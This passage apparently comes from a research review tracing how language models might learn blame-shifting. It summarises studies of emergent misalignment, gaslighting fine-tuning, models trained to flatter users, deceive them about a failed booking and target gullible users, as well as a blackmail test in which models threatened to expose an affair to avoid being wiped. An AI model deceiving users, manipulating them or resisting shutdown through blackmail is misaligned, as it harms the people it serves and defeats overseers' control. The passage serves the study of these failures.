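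In the experiment with inserted comments, Minder and colleagues found that the comments improved the model's choices in the moral dilemmas only when the example conversations used in post-training resembled the comments in style and content. They describe this as binding the assistant to a persona from pretraining. With ordinary example answers, the persona had little influence on those choices. By the same logic, a model could learn a defensive persona from forums without it affecting the chatbot, if nothing in post-training connects the two.

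Studies disagree about the best time to add text. Minder and colleagues changed their models' values only when the comments appeared from the start, but Tice and colleagues found that documents added late worked nearly as well as those added throughout. A short exposure may have been enough in that study because the documents described situations very close to the test questions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data the same and varied when safety measures began. With standard text generation, models were often most robust when the measures started after 20% to 60% of pretraining.

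### From text about AI to quarrels between people

These experiments show that pretraining text can shape how a finished chatbot behaves, but not that it teaches chatbots to shift blame. Most of the documents added in the main study were about AI systems, so there is an obvious reason they would influence a model that is told it is an AI. That reason does not apply to a forum quarrel between two people about a deleted post.

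A side experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests how much a close match matters. They added about 880 million tokens of classic fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about matching situations did, even though both featured AI. Point of view also mattered in the comments that Minder and colleagues inserted. In a small-scale test, third-person versions barely improved how well a model followed the principles.

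*Story Imprinting* provides some evidence in the other direction, since its stories did change how a finished model treated rude users. But the characters were advisers, which made them easy to associate with an assistant, and this may be harder with ordinary forum posters.

Of the tests in the main study, the personality questionnaire comes closest to measuring how a model treats people. One question asks whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business as payback, and two of the four suggested replies are hacking and spreading rumours. The aligned documents reduced two of the three dark traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, in the base models, but post-training removed most of the differences between conditions. Post-training may therefore remove pretraining's influence on how a model treats people more easily than its influence on high-stakes decisions about AI. The questionnaire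 is still a limited test of how a model would behave in a real argument, since choosing a peaceful option from a list is easier than admitting a mistake to an angry user.

These experiments also used far higher concentrations of the text they tested than a natural corpus is likely to contain, so their results do not imply an effect at natural concentrations. Suppose again that one in a thousand Reddit documents in Dolma is a DARVO reply. If those replies are as long as the average Reddit document there, they would total about 89 million tokens, or 0.003% of the corpus. The synthetic documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text, more than 300 times that share, and the 4chan posts made up as much as 25%.

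People could deliberately raise the share of manipulative rhetoric in pretraining data above its natural level. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show that people could feasibly plant harmful text in pretraining data through comment sections and other public discussion pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much of that text survives web crawling and data cleaning. The same method might help researchers estimate how many ordinary quarrels reach a model, and so choose a realistic amount to test.

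## Further training on social-media posts and manipulative dialogues

Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain a model can train an existing one a little further on text of their choice. They can train it to predict more raw text, such as social-media posts, or to give the replies in a set of example conversations, which is one form of fine-tuning. Both methods need very little text. In the Twitter/X study described below, each model trained on 1.22 million tokens of posts, whereas the pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues used about 400,000 times as many. The lower cost lets researchers repeat an experiment with several models and mixtures of text.

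However, such experiments show what a model can learn, not necessarily how a released chatbot acquired its habits. In further training, the chosen text comes late and is often not mixed with other text, unlike the forum text in a pretraining corpus. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that data from later in training has a larger influence on behaviour. They also argue that explaining why a behaviour developed requires studying the training process, because a finished model shows only the result. And since the starting model has already been trained on much of the web, new text may bring out a tactic that it had already learned.

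### Junk posts from Twitter/X

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social-media text makes a model worse at reasoning, less safe and less pleasant. They started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short (fewer than 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes), while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had received no response. Under the second definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. Conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasting about one's lifestyle counted as junk, and thoughtful or informative posts served as the control. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

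The researchers trained four small, openly available models on each set of posts: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B. All four had already been through post-training. They then trained each model on 5,000 example instructions with answers so that it could still follow requests.

The clearest decline was in reasoning. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B answered 77.2% correctly without training on any posts, 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on junk, defined here as short, popular posts. The three Qwen models also did worse after junk than after control posts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Llama gave many of its wrong answers without any reasoning, a habit it may have learned from very short texts.

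With junk defined by content, Llama scored 76.6% after training on control posts and 67.7% after training on junk alone. When a fifth of the training text came from the control posts, it scored 77.6%, and the harm had disappeared. Pretraining text is far more mixed than that, so the result for pure junk is a poor guide to the effect of junk in ordinary amounts.

The safety scores show why the control posts were necessary. On a scale from 0 to 100 for compliance with harmful requests, Llama scored 61.4 without training on posts, 84.4 after training on posts classed as junk by their content, and 83.8 after training on the thoughtful control posts. Without the control posts, the increase would have looked like an effect of junk content, although the thoughtful posts raised compliance almost as much.

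### What happened to the personality scores

The researchers also gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model selects what it would do in a given situation. In the table, higher scores mean more of the trait, and "junk" means short, popular posts.

| Model | Psychopathy, no posts | Control posts | Junk posts | Narcissism, no posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
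| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 |

Only Llama showed a large rise in psychopathy, and the control posts account for about half of it. In the Qwen models, the score was 1 to 8 points higher after junk than after control posts, though in Qwen3 4B both kinds of post lowered it sharply. Llama's score also did not rise steadily with the amount of junk. A half-and-half mixture produced 29.4, less than the control posts alone. Narcissism is arguably closer than psychopathy to claiming injury when criticised. It was higher after junk than after control posts in three of the four models, but in Qwen3 4B it was still lower than with no posts.

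The short, popular posts contained more anger, insults and negative sentiment than the control posts, and used "I" and "me" more often. Xing and colleagues didn't vary these features separately, so they treat them as possible contributors to the personality scores. In tests that separated length from popularity, selecting posts by length alone raised compliance with harmful requests by 28.6 points compared with the control, and selecting by popularity alone raised it by 6.4. Much of the safety effect may therefore be due to the posts' length rather than their content.

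The study is also less relevant to DARVO than its source suggests. A post of fewer than 30 tokens has little room for both a complaint and a reply, and the researchers didn't select posts for being manipulative. The models may have learned a hostile tone from the posts, but they probably saw few complete DARVO sequences.

### How far repair worked

To undo the damage, the researchers trained the Llama model that had learned from short, popular posts on up to 50,000 example instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. The model recovered only partly, remaining 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 17.4 points worse on safety. Further training on clean web text, up to 2.4 million tokens, helped less.

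The examples came from a general-purpose collection and were not chosen to correct these faults. Commercial post-training is much more extensive and includes rewards, so this experiment cannot show whether it would have removed the damage. The damage also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. With a rate ten times lower, the gap between junk and control on a test of finding information in long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. With a rate ten times higher, even the control posts cut the score on that test to less than half of the original.

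### Whether a questionnaire predicts conduct in a dispute

Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT because respondents make decisions in concrete situations, whereas in an ordinary questionnaire they describe themselves. That is an improvement, but choosing from a list still differs from answering an angry user. The questionnaire that Tice and colleagues used has the same limitation.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that the traits models report do not consistently predict what they do in tasks. One objection is that such studies use questionnaires meant for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. He compared 25 models' answers with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The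 average correlation was close to zero, at 0.09, though it reached 0.40 for long-windedness.

Contreras also found that on one factor, responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed better with other language models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). So a model's self-report that it takes criticism well is weak evidence of how people would find its replies, even if a second model's rating agrees.

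*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more hopeful about self-reports. It argues that they match behaviour in some cases but not others, and tests how the match depends on the instrument and the session. Earlier studies usually gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, and often asked about broad traits when the task concerned something specific. Asking a model during a dispute how it intends to respond may therefore be more informative than measuring its narcissism beforehand, although if a researcher has already set up the dispute, it is simpler to read the model's reply.

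There is also evidence that training a model on questionnaire answers can change its other choices. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer personality questionnaires as a manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person would. The smallest training set had only 36 items. The researchers balanced the answers between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" so the models couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

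After training on the manipulative answers, the models approved of harmful actions in 54.0% of dilemmas where the harm was unjustified by any usual standard, up from 22.3%. Models trained on the narcissistic answers lied for gain in about 54% of trials of a payoff game, compared with 34% before training. Neither task appeared in the training data. Training that targets either questionnaire answers or decisions can evidently shift both, even if the two are poorly correlated across ordinary models. However, these decisions were also choices between fixed options, and nobody in the game accused the model of lying.

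### Training on gaslighting dialogues

Unlike the posts in the Twitter/X study, the training text in *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was manipulative by design. The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used 2,000 dialogues in which an assistant playing a psychologist tries to make an unhappy user think badly of themselves. ChatGPT wrote the dialogues, so none of the text came from forums. It also wrote a supportive version of each manipulative reply.

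The researchers fine-tuned three open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters) on the manipulative replies. In one variant, they added direct preference optimization (DPO) to make those replies even more probable. They then gave the models dialogues held back from training and had GPT-4 score each model's replies on eight measures: whether they were supportive, whether they were empathetic, and whether they were likely to cause self-doubt, self-blame, confusion, anxiety, depression or low self-esteem.

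The combined score, in which higher is better for the user, fell by 29.3% for Llama 2, 26.8% for Vicuna and 31.8% for Mistral. On this measure, fewer than 2,000 dialogues were enough to make all three more prone to gaslighting. Three methods of training on the supportive replies raised the score by 12.05% on average. The most effective method trained the model to prefer a supportive reply over a manipulative one, even when the earlier part of the dialogue was manipulative. It raised the score of Vicuna, the weakest model, by 26.2%.

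The preceding conversation had a considerable effect on the models' replies. Before any fine-tuning, Vicuna and Mistral gave worse replies the longer the manipulation had gone on. After the manipulative training, they gave poor replies even when little manipulation had come before. After the supportive training, a long history of manipulation affected their replies less. Training can thus change how much prior manipulation it takes to produce poor replies. But every test began with some manipulation already in the dialogue, so the results don't show how often the models would reply poorly to a neutral prompt.

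General safety and helpfulness tests would have missed the change, so a chatbot could pass them and still undermine its users' confidence. After one variant of the manipulative training, Vicuna became somewhat more willing to answer dangerous questions, but Llama 2 hardly changed and Mistral became less willing. Vicuna's score on a standard helpfulness test barely changed.

The study provides good evidence that deliberate training can produce manipulative replies at low cost. It is more limited as evidence about DARVO because the users in the dialogues were unhappy about their own lives, not about the assistant, so the models learned to blame people without first having to deny anything. GPT-4 also judged each reply's probable effect on a user, and no users took part. Its scores correlated reasonably well with those of two human annotators (between about 0.61 and 0.81, depending on the measure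 and annotator), but the annotators were also guessing.

### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Models trained on the gaslighting dialogues did roughly what the dialogues had taught them, but other experiments have produced behaviour that was not in the training data. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Jan Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and its answers to questions unrelated to programming then included suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers also produced it with incorrect advice, and even with data that looked harmless, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

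Domingues and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, one at a time, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, excluding items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the bad answers must have caused most of the shift in behaviour.

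They expressed each change as a share of the room a behaviour had left to rise:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. If a model's rate of deceptive answers rose from 50% to 71%, $\Delta$ would be 0.42.

Deception increased on average in all eight models, by only 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B and by 0.334 to 0.641 in the other seven. Abusive content rose most in Ministral-3-14B, by 0.644, and by less than 0.05 in the two newest models. Of the eight measures, these two are the closest to the denials and attacks in DARVO. None of the eight measures covers role reversal, and the deception test doesn't require the model to respond to a complaint.

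Training on bad answers to mathematics problems raised deception by 0.31 across the eight models, even though the tests excluded mathematics. The same models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used. Training on insecure code, which first produced the effect, also led to no misaligned answers on those questions here, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. A short general test can therefore miss a specific change, much as the dangerous questions missed gaslighting.

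Some of these figures may reflect mistakes rather than dishonesty. The deception score depends on a reference answer, so a model that has lost knowledge can look deceptive. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, which may have inflated its results. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Qwen3.8-27B may have been resistant because the training method altered less of its internals.

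Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment, but this apparent recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Length could similarly distort an experiment with forum quarrels, which may differ from calm threads in length as well as content.

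Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Marks and colleagues argue that such training strengthens a malicious persona from pretraining. Others emphasise the intent that the data seems to imply, or the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on the original model as well as the new data, which fits the persona explanation but does not prove it.

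### A tactic that was not in the added data

Finding the same tactic in a model's training data and its replies does not prove that the model copied it. Suppose a chatbot trained on forum quarrels starts to deny mistakes and blame its users. It may have copied the quarrels, but if training on incorrect mathematics can make a model more deceptive, then training on quarrels may have made the chatbot worse in general, with denial and blame as part of the result.

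The questionnaire experiment shows that such training can affect traits it does not target. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on narcissistic answers, the average narcissism score rose by 1.04 on a 1-to-5 scale. The psychopathy score rose by 1.20, although the training items were all about narcissism. If researchers had measured only psychopathy, they might have concluded that the models had learned it directly from the data.

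Comparison datasets can help separate copying from general deterioration. In an invented example, a chatbot uses DARVO in 1% of its replies to justified complaints. The rate is 3% after training on bad mathematics, 4% after hostile posts that contain no DARVO, and 9% after quarrels full of it. General deterioration and hostility could account for about 3 points of the 8-point increase after the quarrels. The remaining 5 would be reasonable evidence that the model learned from the DARVO sequence itself, provided the datasets matched in length and format. If all three datasets had produced 9%, there would be no reason to think the model had copied DARVO from the quarrels.

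A stronger test would add an arbitrary detail to the quarrels, such as a rare phrase that accompanies every claim of injury. If the chatbot used the same phrase when it claimed to be the victim, general deterioration would be a poor explanation. In *Story Imprinting*, models picked up similarly arbitrary habits, such as talking about bees, that they were unlikely to develop for any other reason.

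Emergent misalignment also makes it hard to tell where a model learned a manipulative tactic. A model that starts lying after training on incorrect mathematics did not learn to lie from the mathematics. It probably drew on something it learned earlier, most likely in pretraining, though not necessarily from the forum threads in the pretraining data.

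## Reward experiments and comparisons with human answers

The experiments with social-media posts and gaslighting dialogues gave models examples to imitate. Reward training instead reinforces whichever of the model's own replies score well, so manipulation can become more common even if nobody intended it or wrote an example.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, which makes these ratings attractive as a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model learns from such ratings when users approve of harmful replies. The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. The researchers then trained the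 model to make replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage the desire |
| Help with a booking | Good news, since they disliked hearing about errors | Claim success after the booking tool failed, or talk the user out of booking |
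| Advice on a risky decision | Later replies, once they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, almost all the model's replies were harmless, apart from some of its advice on risky decisions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. When a cook with a history of overdose considered taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained model called it "a great idea".

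The booking assistant came closest to DARVO, because it lied about its own failure. But the simulated users could not see that the tool had failed, so they had nothing to complain about, and each conversation ended after two exchanges. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would have responded to a user who found no table at the restaurant and came back to complain. Williams and colleagues also mention a study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors (2024), which found initial evidence that models trained on human ratings learn to convince people that wrong answers are right. This behavior is closer to denial, though it still involves no attack.

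The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The results are good evidence that such ratings can produce manipulation, but they don't show how many real users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that very few such users would be enough to produce it, and they tested this in the therapy setting.

### Finding the susceptible users

In that test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described these susceptible users as easily influenced. It learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave well with everyone else. In further experiments, with half the users susceptible, the model could also identify them by arbitrary traits, by small differences in their first message, or by what they wrote later in the conversation, though some of these cues were slightly harder to use.

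To illustrate the effect, the researchers gave the trained model two nearly identical messages from a chef called Mateo, who admitted shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. When the profile described Mateo as independent, the model praised him for acknowledging the harm and offered to explore the causes. When it described him as gullible, the model called his staff and family "weak and incompetent" and blamed them for his stress, giving him a counter-accusation even though he had accepted responsibility.

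### Safeguards that failed

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the therapy and political settings the model still learned to write harmful replies from the borderline conversations that remained.

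In the booking setting, the same filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether all the subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the model agreed that the subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first, without mentioning the failure. A chatbot trained with a filter for open denials and insults might similarly learn politer ways to avoid blame.

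Standard tests were poor at detecting the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the one that had learned to target 2% of users was practically indistinguishable from the original. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores without making it much less harmful to the simulated users.

### Training to win an audience

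Users seem unlikely to reward a model for attacking them, but an audience can reward attacks on somebody else. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two messages on the same subject. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

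GPT-4o checked the models' messages for five problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after the second version of the method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
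| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation rate fell there, even though its posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons with the original model's. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen under a different version of the training.

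Competition may not have caused all of these increases. Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often after training, yet its pitches won only 50.5% of comparisons with the original model's, so misrepresentation hardly helped it win. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from extra training alone. There is some evidence that the gains in persuasiveness apply to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

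Populism is the measure most relevant to DARVO. In one example, the original model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without naming an enemy. After training, it described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which attacks an opponent and presents the candidate's side as under assault. An agent that blogs about a critic is in a similar position to the candidate because other people judge the post. If developers rewarded agents for winning readers' approval, attacks like the one on Shambaugh could become more common.

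### Did the reward invent the tactic or select it?

A reward can strengthen only what a model already produces. In both studies, the models generated every message they learned from. Selection is enough to explain the populism, since about a quarter of the campaign statements were populist before any training.

It is less obvious for the therapy setting, where the original model almost never encouraged harm. Williams and colleagues usually sampled 160 conversations per setting in each round. If the model produces a tactic with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of those conversations contains it is

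$$1 - (1 - p)^{160}.$$

For a tactic that appears in 1% of conversations, this probability is about 80%. For one that appears in 0.01%, it is 1.6%, so the tactic would probably not appear in the first few rounds of training. Once a tactic appears, it can spread quickly. If each round doubled its odds, a tactic that began at 0.1% would appear in about half of conversations after ten rounds.

The model may also have reached its worst replies gradually. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training method was good at finding small changes to harmless replies that raised the reward. A slightly more indulgent answer to someone who wants to smoke might score well and shift the model, so that its next batch of answers is even more indulgent. Each round only selects among existing replies, but after many rounds the model can produce replies that the original would practically never have written.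 In that sense the reward can produce a new tactic, although the model probably learned the phrases and arguments from earlier text.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring how probable the trained model's manipulative replies were under the original model. If the reward selected an existing tactic, the original model should occasionally produce similar replies. If the tactic developed gradually, each round's replies should be less probable under the original model than those of the round before. Finding the tactic in the original model would not prove that it came from web text, because that model had already been through post-training. Researchers would also need to look for it in the base model, and ideally apply the same reward to models whose pretraining text contained different amounts of quarrelling. Williams and colleagues write that it is "somewhat unclear"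 how much sycophancy comes from reward training and how much from pretraining data.

### Chatbots are kinder than Reddit

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure covers general requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum (Stanford University, 2026). The result suggests that chatbots don't simply copy the answers people give in advice forums, because they would then criticise advice seekers about as often as people do.

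The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, which makes the gap larger than a 49% relative increase would be. On the general requests, Reddit users and professional advice columnists endorsed what the advice seeker had done or planned to do in 39% of their clear verdicts. The models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%. A 48% relative increase would have given about 58%.

The Reddit comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the forum. But the forum's figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models could therefore differ from the forum only by siding with the poster, and choosing between the two verdicts at random would have produced that result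 about half the time.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that the models had to answer these posts with only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for guilty and not guilty. This format encouraged the models to imitate the forum, yet they disagreed with it half the time, which is evidence against the idea that they reproduce its judgement of each case. They could still be imitating it more crudely. If the forum finds most posters not guilty, a model that had learned only this overall tendency would also acquit many of the guilty ones. The general requests are stronger evidence against copying because the researchers did not select them by verdict.

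Rewards are a plausible reason for the difference. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In two of the experiments, including the one with live conversations, they also rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the system with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more inclined to appease users, but they did not test this by training a model or comparing chatbots with their base models. *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist who was not an author of the study, as saying it is hard to know whether chatbots are "mirroring human societies" or doing something different.

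The web also contains a lot of uncritical support, such as comments from friends telling someone they did nothing wrong. A chatbot could have learned its reassuring phrases from such comments and come to use them more often because users reward them. The comparison with Reddit is therefore evidence against chatbots copying the average forum reply, but not against their learning from web text in general.

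### Taking the side of a user who is in the wrong

A chatbot that agrees with everything a user says is doing the opposite of DARVO towards that user, but many disputes also involve someone who isn't in the conversation. One user in the study had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. O'Brien reports that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the user "commendable" for having looked for a bin. A popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. ChatGPT had made the first two moves of DARVO on the user's behalf by excusing the user and accusing someone else.

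Such advice can affect how people treat each other. In one of the experiments, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and they were about 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

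There was no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live conversations, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from its criticism. Affirming a user also does not always mean blaming someone else. For the Reddit posts, the models gave only a verdict, so the 51% figure does not measure how often they would have added a counter-accusation. To measure that, researchers would have to let the models answer in full and check whether each reply blames the person the user wronged.

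### Giving way to a false correction

Chatbots also often abandon a correct answer when a user says it is wrong. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers told it the answer was wrong and asked it to check again.

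| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.2% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | 41.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 40.5% | 42% |

Accuracy fell by 25.6 to 28.8 percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the models abandoned more than a third of their correct answers. They often invented reasons for the change. In one example, a model correctly counted four people wearing hats, then switched to five after the challenge and gave a new explanation. Accuracy fell by more than 53 points on a separate set of 1,025 questions, but the researchers had chosen those questions partly because models had already changed their answers to them.

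These models accepted blame when they had done nothing wrong, which is the reverse of DARVO. If they had learned mainly from people who never back down in online arguments, they should have stood by their answers more often. Giving way is easier to explain as a side effect of rewards for agreement, though polite concessions are also common in web text.

More recent models still tend to avoid contradicting users, at least in a related test. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5, in five languages. Simulated users asked for reading suggestions or search terms and mentioned a false claim in passing. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies, but typically fewer than half of those said outright that the claim was false. In 29.4% of all replies, the models mixed pushback with praise or agreement. These figures are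 not comparable with the results from Zhu and colleagues, because the user in this test made the mistake at the start and never rejected a correct answer. But they suggest that current models are more likely to be vague than aggressive when they disagree with a user.

### Why a model that yields may still counter-attack

A chatbot that often gives in may still sometimes insult the user. For example, it could give in to 40% of false corrections, politely defend its answer 59.9% of the time and insult the user 0.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues scored only whether the answer changed, so a polite defence and an insult would both have counted as standing firm. Even if someone read 1,025 replies and found no insults, the true rate could still be close to 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

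Counter-attacks might also be concentrated in particular conversations. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users behaved well on average but very differently when it detected a gullible user. An accusation of bad faith might trigger a similar change. Khashabi told O'Brien that models become more sycophantic the more emphatic the user is, which suggests that pressure usually makes them yield. But emphatic users aren't necessarily hostile, and some conversations may not follow the general trend.

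Tests with false corrections also don't show what a model does when the user is right. Suppose a chatbot accepts 95% of justified complaints and 40% of unjustified ones. Its developer trains it to be less sycophantic, and the rates fall to 80% and 10%. A test with false corrections would show only the improvement from 40% to 10%. But the chatbot now refuses to admit 20% of its real mistakes, up from 5%, so it makes the first move of DARVO, denial, four times as often when it is wrong.

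## Tracing a behaviour to a training stage or to particular documents

The experiments described so far changed a model's training and measured the result. A researcher who finds DARVO in a finished chatbot must instead work back from the behaviour to its source. The fullest published attempt to do this concerns blackmail by Anthropic's Claude models.

### Anthropic's blackmail investigation

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional situations where they could gain something by behaving badly. In one, a model with access to company email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. As with DARVO, this behaviour could have come from pretraining text or from later training, though it is not itself DARVO because nobody has accused the model of anything.

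*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. It might have been a side effect of other training, such as training to improve the models' abilities. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on tendencies learned in pretraining. The paper concludes that the gaps were largely responsible. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model was an agent with tools.

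On this account, the model treats the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

Their first piece of evidence is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved less when the prompt called it Claude than when the prompt used other, randomly chosen names. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character, though the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name. But a model that had learned sabotage from badly designed rewards could show the same pattern if safety training had then suppressed the sabotage only for Claude. The result is therefore better evidence about the source of the restraint than about the source of the misbehaviour.

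The researchers then tried to change the pretraining prior. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories in which an AI behaves well, followed by ordinary example conversations. This is a form of synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations, yet the resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

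Finally, Kutasov and colleagues gave reward training to four versions of a smaller Claude model. Three had already trained on constitution documents and kept the benefits, and the fourth also improved. They take this as evidence against the first two explanations, presumably because blackmail should have become more common if the rewards taught it. However, they used only reward training that targets harmlessness, which they considered the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other abilities had caused the blackmail.

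### Whether the remedies identify the cause

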